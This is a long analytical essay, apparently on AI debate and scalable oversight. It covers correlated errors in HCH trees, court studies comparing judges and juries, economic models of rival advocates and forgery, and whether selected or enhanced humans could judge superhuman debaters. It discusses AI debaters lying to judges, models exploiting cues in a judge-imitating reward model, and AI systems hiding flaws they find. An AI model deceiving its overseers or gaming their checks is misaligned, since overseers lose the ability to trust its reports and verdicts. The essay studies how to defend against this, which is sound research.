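|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | Over 99.9% |
| One in ten | 88% | 99% |
| Half | 60% | 95% |
| All | 37% | 90% |

A vote among copies of an ordinary human beats a single copy of the better human only if the voters share fewer than about 7% of their errors. The nine AI judges whose errors researchers compared shared far more than that, although they were different models.

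Christiano makes the same distinction using himself as the base human. He might have a destructive urge one day in a million, and a group of copies could make that kind of failure much rarer. But if a clever argument persuaded him to sabotage the work, showing it to ten copies would persuade all ten. To prevent this kind of shared error, he proposes limiting what each copy sees, which makes the tree somewhat less capable.

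The contrast grows with the size of the tree. Suppose, unrealistically, that every copy in cousin_it's tree of 1.1 billion has to be right. Thirteen independent attempts at each step would give the ordinary human a 98% chance of success, while the better human would need only seven for 96%. That saves about half the work but is not decisive. If, however, each step had even a one in a billion chance of an error that every copy would make, the tree would succeed only about a third of the time, however many copies voted.

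Real trees can tolerate more error, since some conclusions survive a few wrong steps. In some of the 2018 puzzles, the splitting algorithm also answered with a question mark when the replies it received were inconsistent. Debate offers another check. As Barnes describes it, if someone looking for a flaw follows the tree down to a single small claim and that claim is sound, we can be confident in the whole tree. The check works only if the person judging that last claim would recognise the flaw, and she would miss any mistake that she shares with every copy.

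A better base human therefore helps most if she makes fewer of the errors that her copies share. Greater intelligence would probably remove some of these, such as misunderstanding a technical argument in the same way every time. It is much less likely to remove her bias towards her own opinions, which the psychological evidence suggests has little to do with intelligence. A developer could address that bias more directly by training on several people who disagree and having their imitations vote on each step. The tree would no longer strictly be HCH, since it would contain more than one human, but its members would share fewer mistakes.

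## Expert and lay decision-makers in adversarial courts

Courts are the oldest large-scale example of people choosing between rival advocates who know far more about the case than they do. In some trials, several laypeople who may disagree have to settle on one verdict, while in others a professional judge decides alone. This allows a comparison between decision-makers with years of training and decision-makers with none.

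### Measuring accuracy without knowing the truth

Researchers who test AI debate can choose questions with known answers, but people seldom know for certain whether a trial verdict was right. Researchers who study courts instead check whether two decision-makers agree about the same case, whether a higher court overturns a ruling, or how people respond to invented cases.

The rate at which a trial judge and a jury agree sets an upper limit on their average accuracy. If they disagree in 25% of trials, one of them must be wrong in each of those trials, so their average accuracy can't exceed 87.5%. If both are also wrong in another 10% of trials, perhaps because they trust the same mistaken eyewitness, their average accuracy is 77.5%, even though they still agree in 75% of trials.

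### Trial judges and juries

In the 1950s, Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel asked 555 American trial judges how they would have decided criminal cases that juries had decided, and published the results in *The American Jury* (1966). In *Judge-Jury Agreement in Criminal Cases* (2005), Eisenberg, Hannaford-Agor and colleagues partly repeated the study with felony trials in Los Angeles, the Phoenix area, the Bronx and Washington, DC. They used a questionnaire to ask trial judges for their own verdict before the jury gave its decision.

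| | 1950s (3,576 trials) | 2000–2001 (318 trials) |
|---|---|---|
| Both convict | 64% | 62% |
| Both acquit | 14% | 13% |
| Trial judge would convict, jury acquits | 19% | 19% |
| Trial judge would acquit, jury convicts | 3% | 6% |
| Total agreement | 78% | 75% |

These figures split trials with deadlocked juries evenly between convictions and acquittals.

If jurors made mistakes because they lacked training, they should disagree with trial judges more often in complicated cases. Eisenberg and colleagues found little sign of this. Judge and jury agreed in 76% of trials where the judge rated the evidence as simple and 81% where she rated it as moderately complex. They agreed in only seven of the 13 trials where she rated it as highly complex, but 13 trials are too few to rule out chance. Legal complexity also made little difference.

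Most of the disagreement seems to come from how much proof judges and juries required. When trial judges rated the evidence as middling, they would have convicted 35 defendants whom juries acquitted, and acquitted only 10 whom juries convicted. A jury that weighs the evidence as the judge does, but needs more proof to convict, will produce this pattern. That higher standard can't explain the trials in which only the jury wanted to convict, so judge and jury must also have read some of the evidence differently. Farrell and Givelber (2010), in *Liberation Reconsidered*, likewise describe the disagreements as overwhelmingly a matter of jury leniency.

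Eisenberg and colleagues cite a 1971 questionnaire study in which 106 trial judges put "beyond reasonable doubt" at an 89% probability of guilt, on average, and 25 jurors put it at 79%. From these answers alone, one would expect juries to convict more readily than trial judges, the opposite of the observed pattern.

The data have other weaknesses. The trial judges' verdicts were hypothetical, whereas the juries' verdicts could send people to prison. The researchers chose two of the four courts because of concerns about deadlocked juries. Agreement between judge and jury also varied widely, from 64% in Washington to 89% in the Phoenix area. Finally, the study compares one professional with eight or twelve laypeople who have discussed the case. Pooling independent opinions can make up for weaker individuals, so the result is poor evidence of how a single juror would do.

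Kalven and Zeisel found much the same in civil cases. According to *Decisionmaking About General Damages*, trial judges and juries agreed on 79% of personal injury verdicts, juries were no more inclined than judges to favour the injured person, and the agreement rate was the same for easy and difficult cases.

Professional training therefore makes little measurable difference in ordinary trials. But lawyers prepare ordinary trials for laypeople to follow, and trial judges and jurors each rated fewer than 10% of the felony trials as highly complex. Questions that people would want AI debate to settle, such as whether a safety argument for a new model is sound, are more like the 13 hard trials than the others.

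### Specialists in patent and antitrust cases

Patent cases can depend on difficult technology, and most trial judges are not engineers. Kesan and Ball (2011), in *Judicial Experience and the Efficiency and Accuracy of Patent Adjudication*, analysed the argument for a specialised patent trial court, where judges would build expertise by hearing the same kind of case repeatedly.

In the late 1990s, the appeals court for patents found that trial judges had misinterpreted the wording of patents in about a third of the cases appealed to it. That rate may not hold for all cases, since losing parties mostly appeal when they think they have a chance.

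Reversal rates can even rank trial judges in the wrong order. Suppose a novice and an expert each decide 100 cases. Losing parties appeal 30 of the novice's decisions and win nine times. They appeal only ten of the expert's, because her reasoning gives them few grounds, and win four times. The expert has the worse reversal rate, 40% against 30%, although the higher court reversed fewer than half as many of her decisions.

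More experienced American trial judges rule for patent owners less often, because they more often find that the patent wasn't infringed. They may have learned to recognise weak claims. But patent owners also have some choice about where to sue, so experienced and inexperienced judges may hear different mixes of cases.

The evidence on antitrust, the law against monopolies and price-fixing, bears more directly on judges' training. Baye and Wright (2011), in *Is Antitrust Too Complicated for Generalist Judges?*, used data on litigation in federal district and administrative courts from 1996 to 2006. Parties were significantly more likely to appeal decisions involving complex economic evidence, and significantly less likely to appeal decisions by judges with basic economics training.

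This fits the idea that subject knowledge makes a better judge, and giving someone a short course is far easier than raising their intelligence. But complex cases may involve more money, which would make an appeal more worthwhile whatever the quality of the decision. Judges who take economics courses may already have been more interested in the subject or more careful. A losing party might also be less willing to challenge a judge with a reputation for knowing economics, even when she is wrong.

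*Expertise, Experience, and Ideology on Specialized Courts* (2009) examined rulings from 1997 to 2007 on whether inventions were too obvious to patent. Ideology influenced appeals judges' votes more if they had expertise before joining the court, but experience gained on the court had no such effect. This resembles Kahan's disputed finding that numerate people use their skill to defend their politics. A more knowledgeable judge might follow the argument better without being more impartial.

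### Reasoning errors on the bench

Professional judges also make the mistakes that psychologists find in other people. In *Blinking on the Bench* (Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich, 2007), trial judges took a three-question version of the cognitive reflection test, which includes the bat-and-ball problem. Mass Law Blog reports that 31% got all three questions wrong and only 15% got all three right.

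The blog's author, a lawyer, doubts that such puzzles measure the kind of analysis trial judges are good at. But the researchers also gave the judges legal problems, and absurd settlement demands, irrelevant caps on damages and vivid facts all swayed their decisions, according to ABA Journal's *Judges Flunk Story Problem Test, Showing Intuitive Decision-Making*. Liu and colleagues' judges showed much the same weaknesses in AI debates. Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich (2009) found that administrative law judges, who decide cases within government agencies, also relied mainly on intuition. Rachlinski and Wistrich's review of the research up to 2017, *Judging the Judiciary by the Numbers*, adds that the personal characteristics of judges and parties affect decisions.

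Most of the remedies in *Blinking on the Bench* change the procedure, such as giving trial judges more time, encouraging them to write out their reasons, and using checklists and peer review. ABA Journal also lists training among the remedies, but not selecting cleverer judges.

Jury experiments give some support to both approaches. Margaret Kovera's *Expert Evidence* summarises studies of how jurors respond when an expert witness presents flawed research. Jurors who enjoy thinking better understood why a missing control group matters. Cross-examination didn't seem to make jurors better at noticing flaws. An opposing expert who criticised the research made them more sceptical of expert evidence, whether or not it was sound. In AI debate, a judge who reacted this way would reject honest arguments along with dishonest ones.

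The Association for Psychological Science's *Making Science Clear in Court* is slightly more favourable, concluding that cross-examination and opposing experts sometimes help. It also describes trial judges and lawyers, like juries, as poor evaluators of expert evidence. Hans, a co-author of the 2005 replication, proposes giving jurors tutorials on the science and letting them take notes, ask questions and discuss the evidence during the trial. The tutorials would raise jurors' knowledge, and the other changes would help them use what they already know.

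### When rival advocates make up for a weak judge

Economists have asked when a decision-maker can rely on people who want to influence her. Milgrom and Roberts (1985), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, assume that the parties can hide facts but can't forge them.

A sufficiently shrewd decision-maker may then need only one informant. *Game Theory (Open Access textbook with 165 solved exercises)* (2015) illustrates their argument with a seller who truthfully describes food as "not more than 30% fat". A sceptical buyer assumes that it contains exactly 30%. If the real figure is 20%, the seller does better to say so, and the same reasoning applies to any lower figure. The buyer's scepticism therefore leads the seller to reveal the true figure, but she has to know that fat content matters and which way the seller would like to mislead her.

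A less sophisticated buyer might hear "not more than 30%" and imagine 15%. Competition between parties can protect her if their interests are sufficiently opposed. Suppose a court is about to decide wrongly because the decision-maker doesn't know about a receipt. The party about to lose has the receipt and every reason to produce it. The decision-maker doesn't need to have known that the receipt existed or worked out why the other side never mentioned it.

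In this argument, a good protocol replaces the judge's knowledge and shrewdness, but she must still be able to recognise proof when she sees it. The protocol also fails if the party who stands to lose doesn't have the evidence, or if the other side can produce a convincing forgery. Milgrom and Roberts found that competition alone is not generally enough for an unsophisticated decision-maker, and that in some settings she needs both rival informants and scepticism.

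### Why two advocates can cost less than one investigator

Someone also has to find the evidence. Dewatripont and Tirole (1999), in *Advocates*, explain why hiring two partisans to do this can be cheaper than hiring one neutral investigator.

Suppose that looking for evidence on one side of a dispute costs $1,000 of effort and has a 25% chance of success. The court changes something only if it has evidence for exactly one side. Because it can't see how hard an investigator worked, it can pay him only according to its decision, so a neutral investigator gets a bonus when his evidence leads to a change.

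If an investigator looks into only one side, he has a 25% chance of earning the bonus. If he looks into both, the chance is 2 × 0.25 × 0.75, or 37.5%, because a second discovery would cancel the first. The second search adds only 12.5 percentage points, so the bonus must be at least $8,000 to cover that search's $1,000 cost. At that bonus, the court pays $3,000 on average for $2,000 of work.

With two advocates, the court pays each only if her own side wins. An advocate wins 18.75% of the time if she searches and never if she doesn't, so a fee of $5,333 is enough to induce her to search. The court pays each advocate $1,000 on average, or $2,000 in total. Opposing evidence no longer discourages anyone from searching, because finding it is the other advocate's job. *Partisan Advocates* extends the result to contracts that pay for information as well as for the decision, and again finds partisans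 cheaper than impartial agents.

AI debate resembles this arrangement, because a developer often can't tell how thoroughly a system has searched and rewards it according to the verdict. A lone system rewarded for changing the judge's mind has little reason to look for facts that would cancel its argument, while an opposing debater has a strong reason to find them.

### What happens when advocates can lie

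Forged or distorted evidence changes these conclusions. Hyun Song Shin showed in 1998 that when evidence is fully verifiable, hearing two opposed parties always beats an inquisitorial procedure, in which the decision-maker investigates for herself. He suspected that this result depended on verifiability, and Vaccari's *Competition in Signaling* (2021) proved that it did, using a model in which advocates can lie but face larger penalties for bigger lies. In that model, a decision-maker who is likely to obtain good evidence by herself can do better without the advocates. Kenton and colleagues' AI judges are a practical example, since they did better with the article than with a debate about it.

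In Vaccari's model, both advocates tell the truth when one side's case is overwhelming, because a lie big enough to reverse the decision wouldn't be worth telling. In close cases they sometimes lie, and those are the cases where the decision-maker makes mistakes. If the two advocates are evenly matched, her best response is to side with whoever makes the more extreme claim.

A second advocate can also make decisions worse. *A Case for Competition in Information Provision* (Sanesi and Vaccari, 2026) shows that adding a source with the opposite bias improves decisions if that source faces a large enough penalty for lying. It then keeps the original source in check and adds few distortions of its own. But a sufficiently sceptical decision-maker can get almost all the information from one biased source and may do better than she would with two, in which case the stronger judge gains nothing from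 debate.

*Welfare and competition in expert advice markets* (Albertazzi, Ploner and Vaccari, 2024) tested the theory on 64 decision-makers, who each played 30 rounds. A computer drew a number, usually close to zero, and the decision-maker guessed whether it was positive or negative. One adviser, who knew the number, earned more if the decision-maker guessed positive. In half of the groups, a second adviser earned more if the decision-maker guessed negative. Advisers could report any number between −100 and 100 but paid more the further their report was from the true number.

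| | One adviser | Two opposed advisers |
|---|---|---|
| Correct guesses | 72.2% | 74.0% |
| Average spent on lying, per group | 86 | 182 |

Adding a second adviser doubled the spending on lies and barely improved the guesses. Guesses were right 95% of the time when the two reports agreed, but only 49% of the time, about the same as tossing a coin, when they conflicted. These figures imply that the reports conflicted in nearly half the rounds.

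Better-trained decision-makers might not have gained much from the standard rule, which is to follow the average of the two reports when the advisers are evenly matched. Albertazzi and colleagues also report that people were right 91.2% of the time when the average pointed the right way and 31.4% when it pointed the wrong way. Since overall accuracy was 74%, the average must have pointed the right way in about 71% of rounds, so someone who always followed it would have done slightly worse than the untrained participants. The average may have been wrong in the other rounds because a liar's exaggeration often outweighed an honest report close to zero.

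Other experiments are more favourable to competition, particularly where senders cannot lie outright. In Sheth's *Disclosure of information under competition* (2021), competition between senders increased disclosure and left receivers better off. Competing sellers also disclosed more in Penczynski, Koch and Zhang's *Disclosure of Verifiable Information under Competition*, but buyers only partly allowed for what sellers had left out. Theoretical results are also mixed. *Competing Persuaders in Zero-Sum Games* (2020) cites models in which competition increases disclosure and others in which it reduces it.

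Cheryl Boudreau and Mathew McCubbins compared the effects of the protocol and the judge's ability in experiments with mock jurors. In *Nothing But the Truth?* (2008), competition between experts produced enough truthful statements to improve the jurors' decisions. In *Competition in the Courtroom* (2009), they found that competing testimony alone didn't make unsophisticated jurors decide like sophisticated ones. Opposing experts can therefore improve a weak decision-maker's choices without making them as good as a strong one's.

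### Unequal sides

Real litigants seldom have equal resources. Suppose there is good evidence on both sides of a dispute and the right decision is to change nothing. If each lawyer has a 60% chance of finding her side's evidence, each side wrongly wins 24% of the time. If the richer side's lawyer has an 80% chance and the poorer side's has a 40% chance, the richer side wrongly wins 48% of the time and the poorer side 8%.

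A more intelligent judge can't weigh a document that nobody found. If the protocol included information on how the evidence reached her, she could allow for an imbalance between the sides by being slower to treat the poorer side's silence as an admission.

The gap may also be in access. *Adversarial Scrutiny of Evidentiary Statistical Software* (2022) concerns prosecutors who rely on statistical programs for forensic evidence. The defence has to be able to examine these programs effectively, both at trial and in the earlier hearings where a judge decides whether the jury may see their results. If the defence can't, only one of the trial's two advocates can test the evidence.

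### Where AI debate differs from a trial

In AI debate, a developer can remove much of this inequality by using two copies of the same model and giving them the same documents. However, the copies are likely to overlook the same things. Two human lawyers with different backgrounds may be unequal, but one may notice what the other missed.

In court, witnesses can also go to prison for perjury, and lawyers who lie can lose their licences. An AI debater faces only the penalties its developer builds in. Khan and colleagues' quotation checker worked like such a penalty, since it exposed every invented quotation. Extending it to claims that no program can check would be much harder, and on Sanesi and Vaccari's account, a second debater may not help if it can lie with little penalty.

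The biggest difference between courts and AI debate is the capability gap. Lawyers know more about a case than jurors do, but their abilities are broadly similar, and lawyers can usually explain the case in terms jurors understand. No court has had to choose between advocates far more intelligent than everyone else in the room. Nor has any lawyer practised against the same juror thousands of times, as a debater in training can with an AI judge. The agreement between trial judges and juries is therefore weak evidence that ordinary people could judge superhuman debaters.

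AI developers could directly borrow the burden of proof from criminal trials, where the jury must acquit unless it is nearly sure of guilt. Most debate experiments treat the two answers alike and count a judge who is 51% confident as having decided. A developer who worried most about approving false claims could put the burden of proof on the AI system making the claim and accept the claim only when the judge is nearly certain. This rule would reject more true claims. It would also depend on judges knowing how sure they should be, and the New York student judges and most other judges in these experiments did not.

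## The argument for enhanced human overseers, premise by premise

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the best-known case for raising human intelligence in response to AI, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, they argue that people are so far from solving the alignment problem that a researcher's belief that she has solved it is little evidence that she has. They want to halt frontier AI development, then enhance people to a step or two beyond Einstein or von Neumann and give them years or decades to work on the problem.

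Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who works on human intelligence enhancement and writes online as tsvibt, has a similar hope. His *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* sets the goal of creating many people 7 standard deviations above the average in cognitive ability, a level about one person in a trillion would reach naturally. tsvibt (2025) adds in *HIA and X-risk part 1* that AI researchers would find it harder to dismiss the danger of advanced AI if many obviously brilliant people warned against it.

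These are plans for research and politics. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, comes closer to oversight. He treats enhanced human labour as an intermediate goal that could help make AI systems safe, evaluate their risks and hold back development; evaluating risk is a kind of judging. *We have to Upgrade* argues that people should stay in control of AI long enough to augment their own minds, so in that plan oversight has to work before people are enhanced. *Brain-Computer Interfaces and AI Alignment* mentions that brain implants could give AI systems more information about human values, which would improve human feedback without making anyone a better judge.

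None of them sets out a full case for enhanced people as judges. Such a case would need five premises:

1. Enhancement can produce people well beyond today's best judges.
2. Greater general ability makes people better judges.
3. The judge's ability limits what present protocols can do.
4. AI progress does not overtake the gain before it arrives.
5. A few such people are enough, because developers can train a model on their verdicts and let it judge in their place.

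The argument also needs a reason to prefer an enhanced person to a stronger AI judge, since the large models in Carro and colleagues' study were already more accurate than the human judges. The reason is that an enhanced person would be easier to trust. Yudkowsky and Soares expect modestly enhanced people to keep ordinary human motives, whereas nobody can yet confirm an AI judge's goals.

### How far enhancement could go

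Embryo selection is the only genetic method on sale. Parents using IVF create several embryos, a company estimates each one's future IQ from its DNA, and the parents choose. The expected gain over an average embryo is roughly

gain in IQ points = 15 × *i* × √(*h*/2)

Here *h* is the share of the variation in IQ that the genetic score explains, and *i* is how many standard deviations the best embryo's score is above the average (1.54 for ten embryos and 3.04 for 500). The formula divides by two because siblings vary less genetically than unrelated people do.

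In The Infinitesimal's *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, the geneticist Sasha Gusev took 14% as the most a score of this kind could explain, which gives a gain of about 6 points with ten embryos. The same person's score differs by 8 points on average between two tests taken a month apart. The American company Nucleus Genomics has since reported a model that explains about 19%. According to Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ*, the company projects a gain of 7.2 points, and the formula gives 7.1. Each additional embryo adds less. With 500 embryos and Gusev's 14%, the formula gives 12 points, which matches the figure in *How to Make Superbabies*. Gusev considers even ten healthy embryos optimistic.

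These projections come from adult siblings' DNA and test scores, and nobody has followed children born from embryos chosen this way. In September 2026 an American advertising watchdog concluded that Nucleus's evidence did not show that it could accurately identify which embryo would have the highest IQ as an adult. Nucleus said it would appeal.

Larger gains depend on technology that doesn't exist yet. Benson-Tilsen's preferred method is to build a cell whose genome contains a great many variants linked to high IQ, and grow a baby from it. He assumes 10 standard deviations of selection on a genetic score that explains over 12% of the variation in IQ. He conservatively rounds this down to a ninth, so the gain would be 10 × √(1/9), or about 3.3 standard deviations, which is 50 IQ points. The main obstacle is that nobody yet knows how to give such a cell the epigenomic state (the chemical settings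 that control which genes are active) that it needs for healthy development.

A gain of 50 IQ points is less impressive as a way to find judges. With that gain, children of average parents would have an average IQ of 150, a level that about one person in 2,300, or roughly 3.5 million people, already reaches. To produce judges well above the best of them, a programme would need very able parents, a larger gain, or many children. If the children's scores followed a bell curve around 150, about one in 1,400 would outscore everyone now alive.

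Methods for enhancing adults have lower ceilings or harder engineering problems. Benson-Tilsen puts the optimistic limit for editing genes in adult brains at 2 or 3 standard deviations, because the brain has already developed and many cells would not receive the edits. Current brain implants have fewer than 10,000 connections, and he thinks a large effect on problem-solving would probably take more than a million. *How to Make Superbabies* argues that editing embryos could in principle do far better than choosing among them. But the company covered in Stein's *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (2026) is still trying to show that it can safely repair single disease genes. Jonathan Anomaly of Herasight, which sells embryo tests, says in SynBioBeta's *Herasight Develops Genetic Tests for Embryos* that editing many genes at once "may be quite a few years away".

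### Whether general ability becomes judging ability

Benson-Tilsen points out that judgment and wisdom are themselves difficult cognitive tasks, in reply to people who say the world needs wisdom more than cleverness. He sees no clear point at which more ability would stop helping with them. Yudkowsky and Soares go further and suggest that people beyond Einstein's level might notice when they were rationalising, and might stop expecting clever ideas to work when they don't. If so, enhancement would fix the overconfidence that has hurt human judges in nearly every debate experiment.

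Evidence from ordinary people offers little support for this premise, especially on whether they treat unwelcome conclusions fairly. Measured correlations between reasoning test scores and accuracy at tasks similar to judging range from about 0.15 to 0.30. AI models' judging skills also have not risen reliably with their general ability.

Benson-Tilsen accepts that very clever people deceive themselves, but he thinks understanding makes self-deception harder. People easily talk themselves out of worrying about distant, abstract dangers but rarely do so with near, concrete ones. Someone who understands how HIV spreads will recoil from a used needle even though the virus is invisible. By the same reasoning, a judge who understood AI deception very well might be alarmed by a suspicious argument that another judge found only odd. This is plausible, but the protection it describes comes from understanding,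 and ordinary people can gain a good deal of that by studying.

Correlations also can't show that raising ability would raise judging skill. Able people may judge better partly because they have had more schooling or try harder on tests. Selecting able judges only requires that ability and judging skill be correlated, while enhancement requires that ability cause the skill.

### What selection and training could do now

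A developer can test 1,000 people and hire the best. On any trait that follows a bell curve, the best of 1,000 averages about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean. If the trait has a correlation of 0.3 with judging skill,

expected gain in judging skill = 0.3 × 3.2 ≈ 1 standard deviation

Choosing a judge whose ability is 50 IQ points above average (a little over 3 standard deviations) would improve judging as much as raising an average person's IQ by 50 points. An ability test could identify such a person this week.

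Testing people on judging itself works better. Suppose a developer uses debates so hard that the average judge is right 60% of the time, and judges' true accuracy has a standard deviation of 10 points. (In terms of odds, that is about the spread in skill among the New York judges.) After 50 debates, luck adds a standard deviation of

√(0.6 × 0.4 / 50) ≈ 7 points

The correlation between a judge's record and her real skill is then 10 / √(10² + 7²), or about 0.82, and the judge with the best record out of 1,000 would average about 2.7 standard deviations above the mean in skill. At 11 minutes a debate, the trial takes about nine hours per person. That is around five years of full-time work in total, but a developer could finish in two weeks by having all 1,000 people do the trial in parallel.

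The table compares these options on the assumption that the 0.3 correlation is causal and still holds at extreme levels of ability, and that each standard deviation of skill multiplies the odds of a correct verdict by the same amount.

| Judge | General ability (standard deviations above average) | Judging skill (standard deviations above average) | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average person | 0 | 0 | 60% |
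| Best of ten embryos | 0.5 | 0.1 | 61% |
| Adult gene editing, optimistic limit | 3 | 0.9 | 69% |
| Best of 1,000 on an ability test | 3.2 | 1.0 | 70% |
| Genome built for 50 extra IQ points | 3.3 | 1.0 | 70% |
| Benson-Tilsen's goal | 7 | 2.1 | 79% |
| Best of 1,000 in trial debates | 0.8 | 2.7 | 83% |

The ranking depends on the correlation between test scores and judging accuracy. If it is above about 0.38, someone at Benson-Tilsen's goal would judge better than the best of 1,000 people in trial debates. At 0.6, she would be right about 90% of the time. The true correlation could be that high, because short tests and small numbers of verdicts weaken the measured one. But it would have to be about 0.8 for the 50-point genome to beat the trial debates.

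Developers could also combine selection and enhancement. If adult editing worked, they could offer it to the person who won the trial, and on the same assumptions her accuracy would rise from 83% to about 88%. But as long as the judge comes from today's population, the first large gain comes from selection.

The trial finds people who judge its own debates well, but they may not judge other debates as well. Irving and Askell left open whether skill at weighing arguments carries over between subjects. A trial of 50 debates also could not reveal a rare blind spot that a model in training would find. These limits also apply to enhanced judges, because a developer would have to test them too.

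Training has helped less than selection in experiments so far, though nobody has tried very hard to train judges. Parrish and colleagues' workers improved by about 4 points over a few dozen questions, and Bowman's judges were still sometimes confidently wrong after months of practice. Training aimed at a known mistake might do more. For example, a developer can teach judges in an afternoon to ask for one more round after they change their minds, and rules like this target errors that clever judges also make.

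More time helps a judge when it gives her access to something she lacked. Readers with five minutes for a long story did far worse than readers without a limit. But research time did not make Recchia and colleagues' freelancers more accurate than GPT-4. Giving ordinary judges ten times as long could match one benefit of a judge who thinks ten times as fast, but it can't help them with an idea they would never grasp.

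### Whether the judge is what holds protocols back

Human judges were right only 59% of the time after the debates in Carro and colleagues' study, so their accuracy could be much higher. Theory also suggests that stronger judges would help, since in Li and colleagues' protocol a judge who can settle larger claims needs far fewer debates.

However, researchers who looked for the causes of wrong verdicts seldom found that the judge had reasoned badly. In Khan and colleagues' study, the honest debater's choice of quotations mattered far more than the judge's reasoning. In Elasky and colleagues' study, the successful judges were already about as accurate as their critics. A better debater or critic would have helped more than a cleverer judge in these experiments.

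The best reply is that the judge's ability will become the limit as AI improves. Developers keep improving debaters, so honest debaters will stop choosing bad quotations and critics will find subtler errors, while people stay as they are. Sooner or later the judge will have the deciding evidence in front of her and be unable to follow it. Obfuscated arguments complicate this forecast, because even the far more capable honest debater can't find the flaw in them, and a judge with 50 more IQ points presumably couldn't either.

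Researchers could look for this limit now by giving judges of widely different ability the same debates and repeating the test with stronger and stronger debaters. If the gaps between the judges' scores widened as the debaters improved, judge ability would be becoming the limit, whereas if all the scores rose together, the limit would still be the debaters' ability.

### Whether the gain would arrive in time

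A child born from an embryo chosen this month would turn 20 in 2047 and 25 in 2052. She would probably be about 7 IQ points above her average potential sibling. The methods proposed for gains of 50 points need several scientific advances before the first child can be conceived, so people born that way would start work in the 2050s at the earliest, and probably later.

Yudkowsky and Soares themselves answer "No" in *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?* They compare enhancing people to starting work on a cyborg horse around the time of the first mass-market car. A cyborg horse as fast as a racing car is possible in principle, but cars will reach that speed first. They are no more hopeful about brain implants, since screens already put information into people's heads quickly, and an AI system could use whatever an implant offered thousands of times faster. Carlsmith adds that enhanced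 biological brains can't match AI labour in speed or copying.

For oversight, the judge only has to be good enough to decide between two AI systems, not to keep pace with them. If a fixed level of competence is enough, as in Irving's threshold idea, an enhanced judge who passed it would remain useful however capable the debaters became. If the size of the gap between judge and debaters matters, enhancement only delays the point at which oversight fails. For example, if AI systems gain 100 points of general ability a year on a scale like the one Engels and colleagues used, and enhancement adds 300 points to the judge, she is worth three years of AI progress. But if she takes 20 years to arrive, the gap will have grown by 2,000 points in the meantime.

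A long pause in AI development would completely change this calculation, as most proponents of enhancement know. Yudkowsky and Soares say their plan can't run alongside an AI race. Benson-Tilsen thinks there is probably time, and that delaying AI is only useful if people have some way out to work towards. Narrow AI systems might also speed up the biological research, though enhanced children would still have to grow up. A plan to oversee the next ten years' AI systems with enhanced humans would have to rely on methods for enhancing adults, which are either weak or unproven.

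### Whether a few people would be enough

Twenty enhanced judges could not check everything that AI systems produce. A judge working full-time at 11 minutes per verdict would give about 10,000 verdicts a year. The argument therefore depends on a model that learns to judge as they do, like the reward model in ordinary RLHF.

The best support comes from the 2018 amplification experiments, which needed so few examples per puzzle that one exceptional person could have supplied them. She could also oversee more work if she reviewed only the cases where the model's confidence was low, as human raters did with Google DeepMind's fact-checking system.

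But a verdict contains very little of the thinking behind it. Suppose an enhanced judge rejects a proof because she sees that one step fails in an unusual case. The model receives only the rejection. To reject the next such proof, it must either detect the problem itself or rely on a cue that happened to accompany her rejections, such as a long and untidy argument. An AI system in training can easily exploit a model that relies on cues. A model that can follow her reasoning is a highly capable AI system, and the developer has to find out whether its judgments are honest, which was the original problem.

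The judge could pass on more by writing explanations or by giving fresh verdicts on the current system's answers, but both take up her time. By Yudkowsky's rough estimate, exposing a subtly harmful imitator would take ten judges more than 6,000 years, so the premise depends on Christiano being right that better methods would need far less human work.

If only a small group is enhanced, it may also be hard to control the judges. Yudkowsky and Soares see human motives as the great advantage of enhanced people, but they accept that others may reasonably fear a power grab, and want visibly altruistic candidates, gradual enhancement and a well-designed institution. Carlsmith is more doubtful. He thinks we feel safe around other people largely because society limits what any one person can do, and that nothing guarantees good behaviour from people with a real chance of taking over. People whose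 verdicts shaped every powerful AI system might have such a chance. Benson-Tilsen argues that enhancement is safer when it is widely available, because the majority can then restrain those who misuse it. A plan that relies on a few enhanced people would lack that protection.

### Designing protocols instead of judging

Someone who accepts most of these objections could still argue that an enhanced person would be more useful designing protocols and looking for their flaws than giving verdicts. This is closer to what Yudkowsky, Soares and Benson-Tilsen had in mind, and it avoids two of the weakest premises. The argument no longer depends on judges being what limits present protocols, because she would be changing the protocols. It also doesn't depend on training a model to imitate her, because a good protocol helps every ordinary judge who uses it.

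The history of debate research suggests that insight matters in this work. Barnes and Christiano identified obfuscated arguments after a modest number of trials, and protocol designers have had to deal with them ever since. Later researchers found an error in the main theorem of the prover-estimator protocol. A person who could foresee such problems before anyone built a system on the protocol would be extremely valuable, especially if some failures would allow no second attempt. Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate this ability with Einstein, who worked out general relativity from slight evidence long before satellite clocks confirmed it.

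Other people could also check much of her work. If she proved that a protocol resists some kind of cheating, a program such as Lean's kernel could verify the proof, so nobody would have to trust her reasoning. Others would still have to judge whether her assumptions described real judges and AI systems, but experiments with ordinary people could test many of those assumptions.

AI systems are the obvious alternative to an enhanced human designer. Claude helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, and a model with that ability could presumably start looking for flaws in theorems about debate now. It may lack good judgment about which assumptions matter, though, and a developer who distrusts it can't be sure that it reports every flaw it finds. An enhanced human would be useful for those reasons, but she faces the same delay as an enhanced judge. Researchers chosen from today's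 population could start immediately, and if they were also told to attack each other's protocols and paid for every flaw they found, they wouldn't need to be the cleverest people alive to find some.
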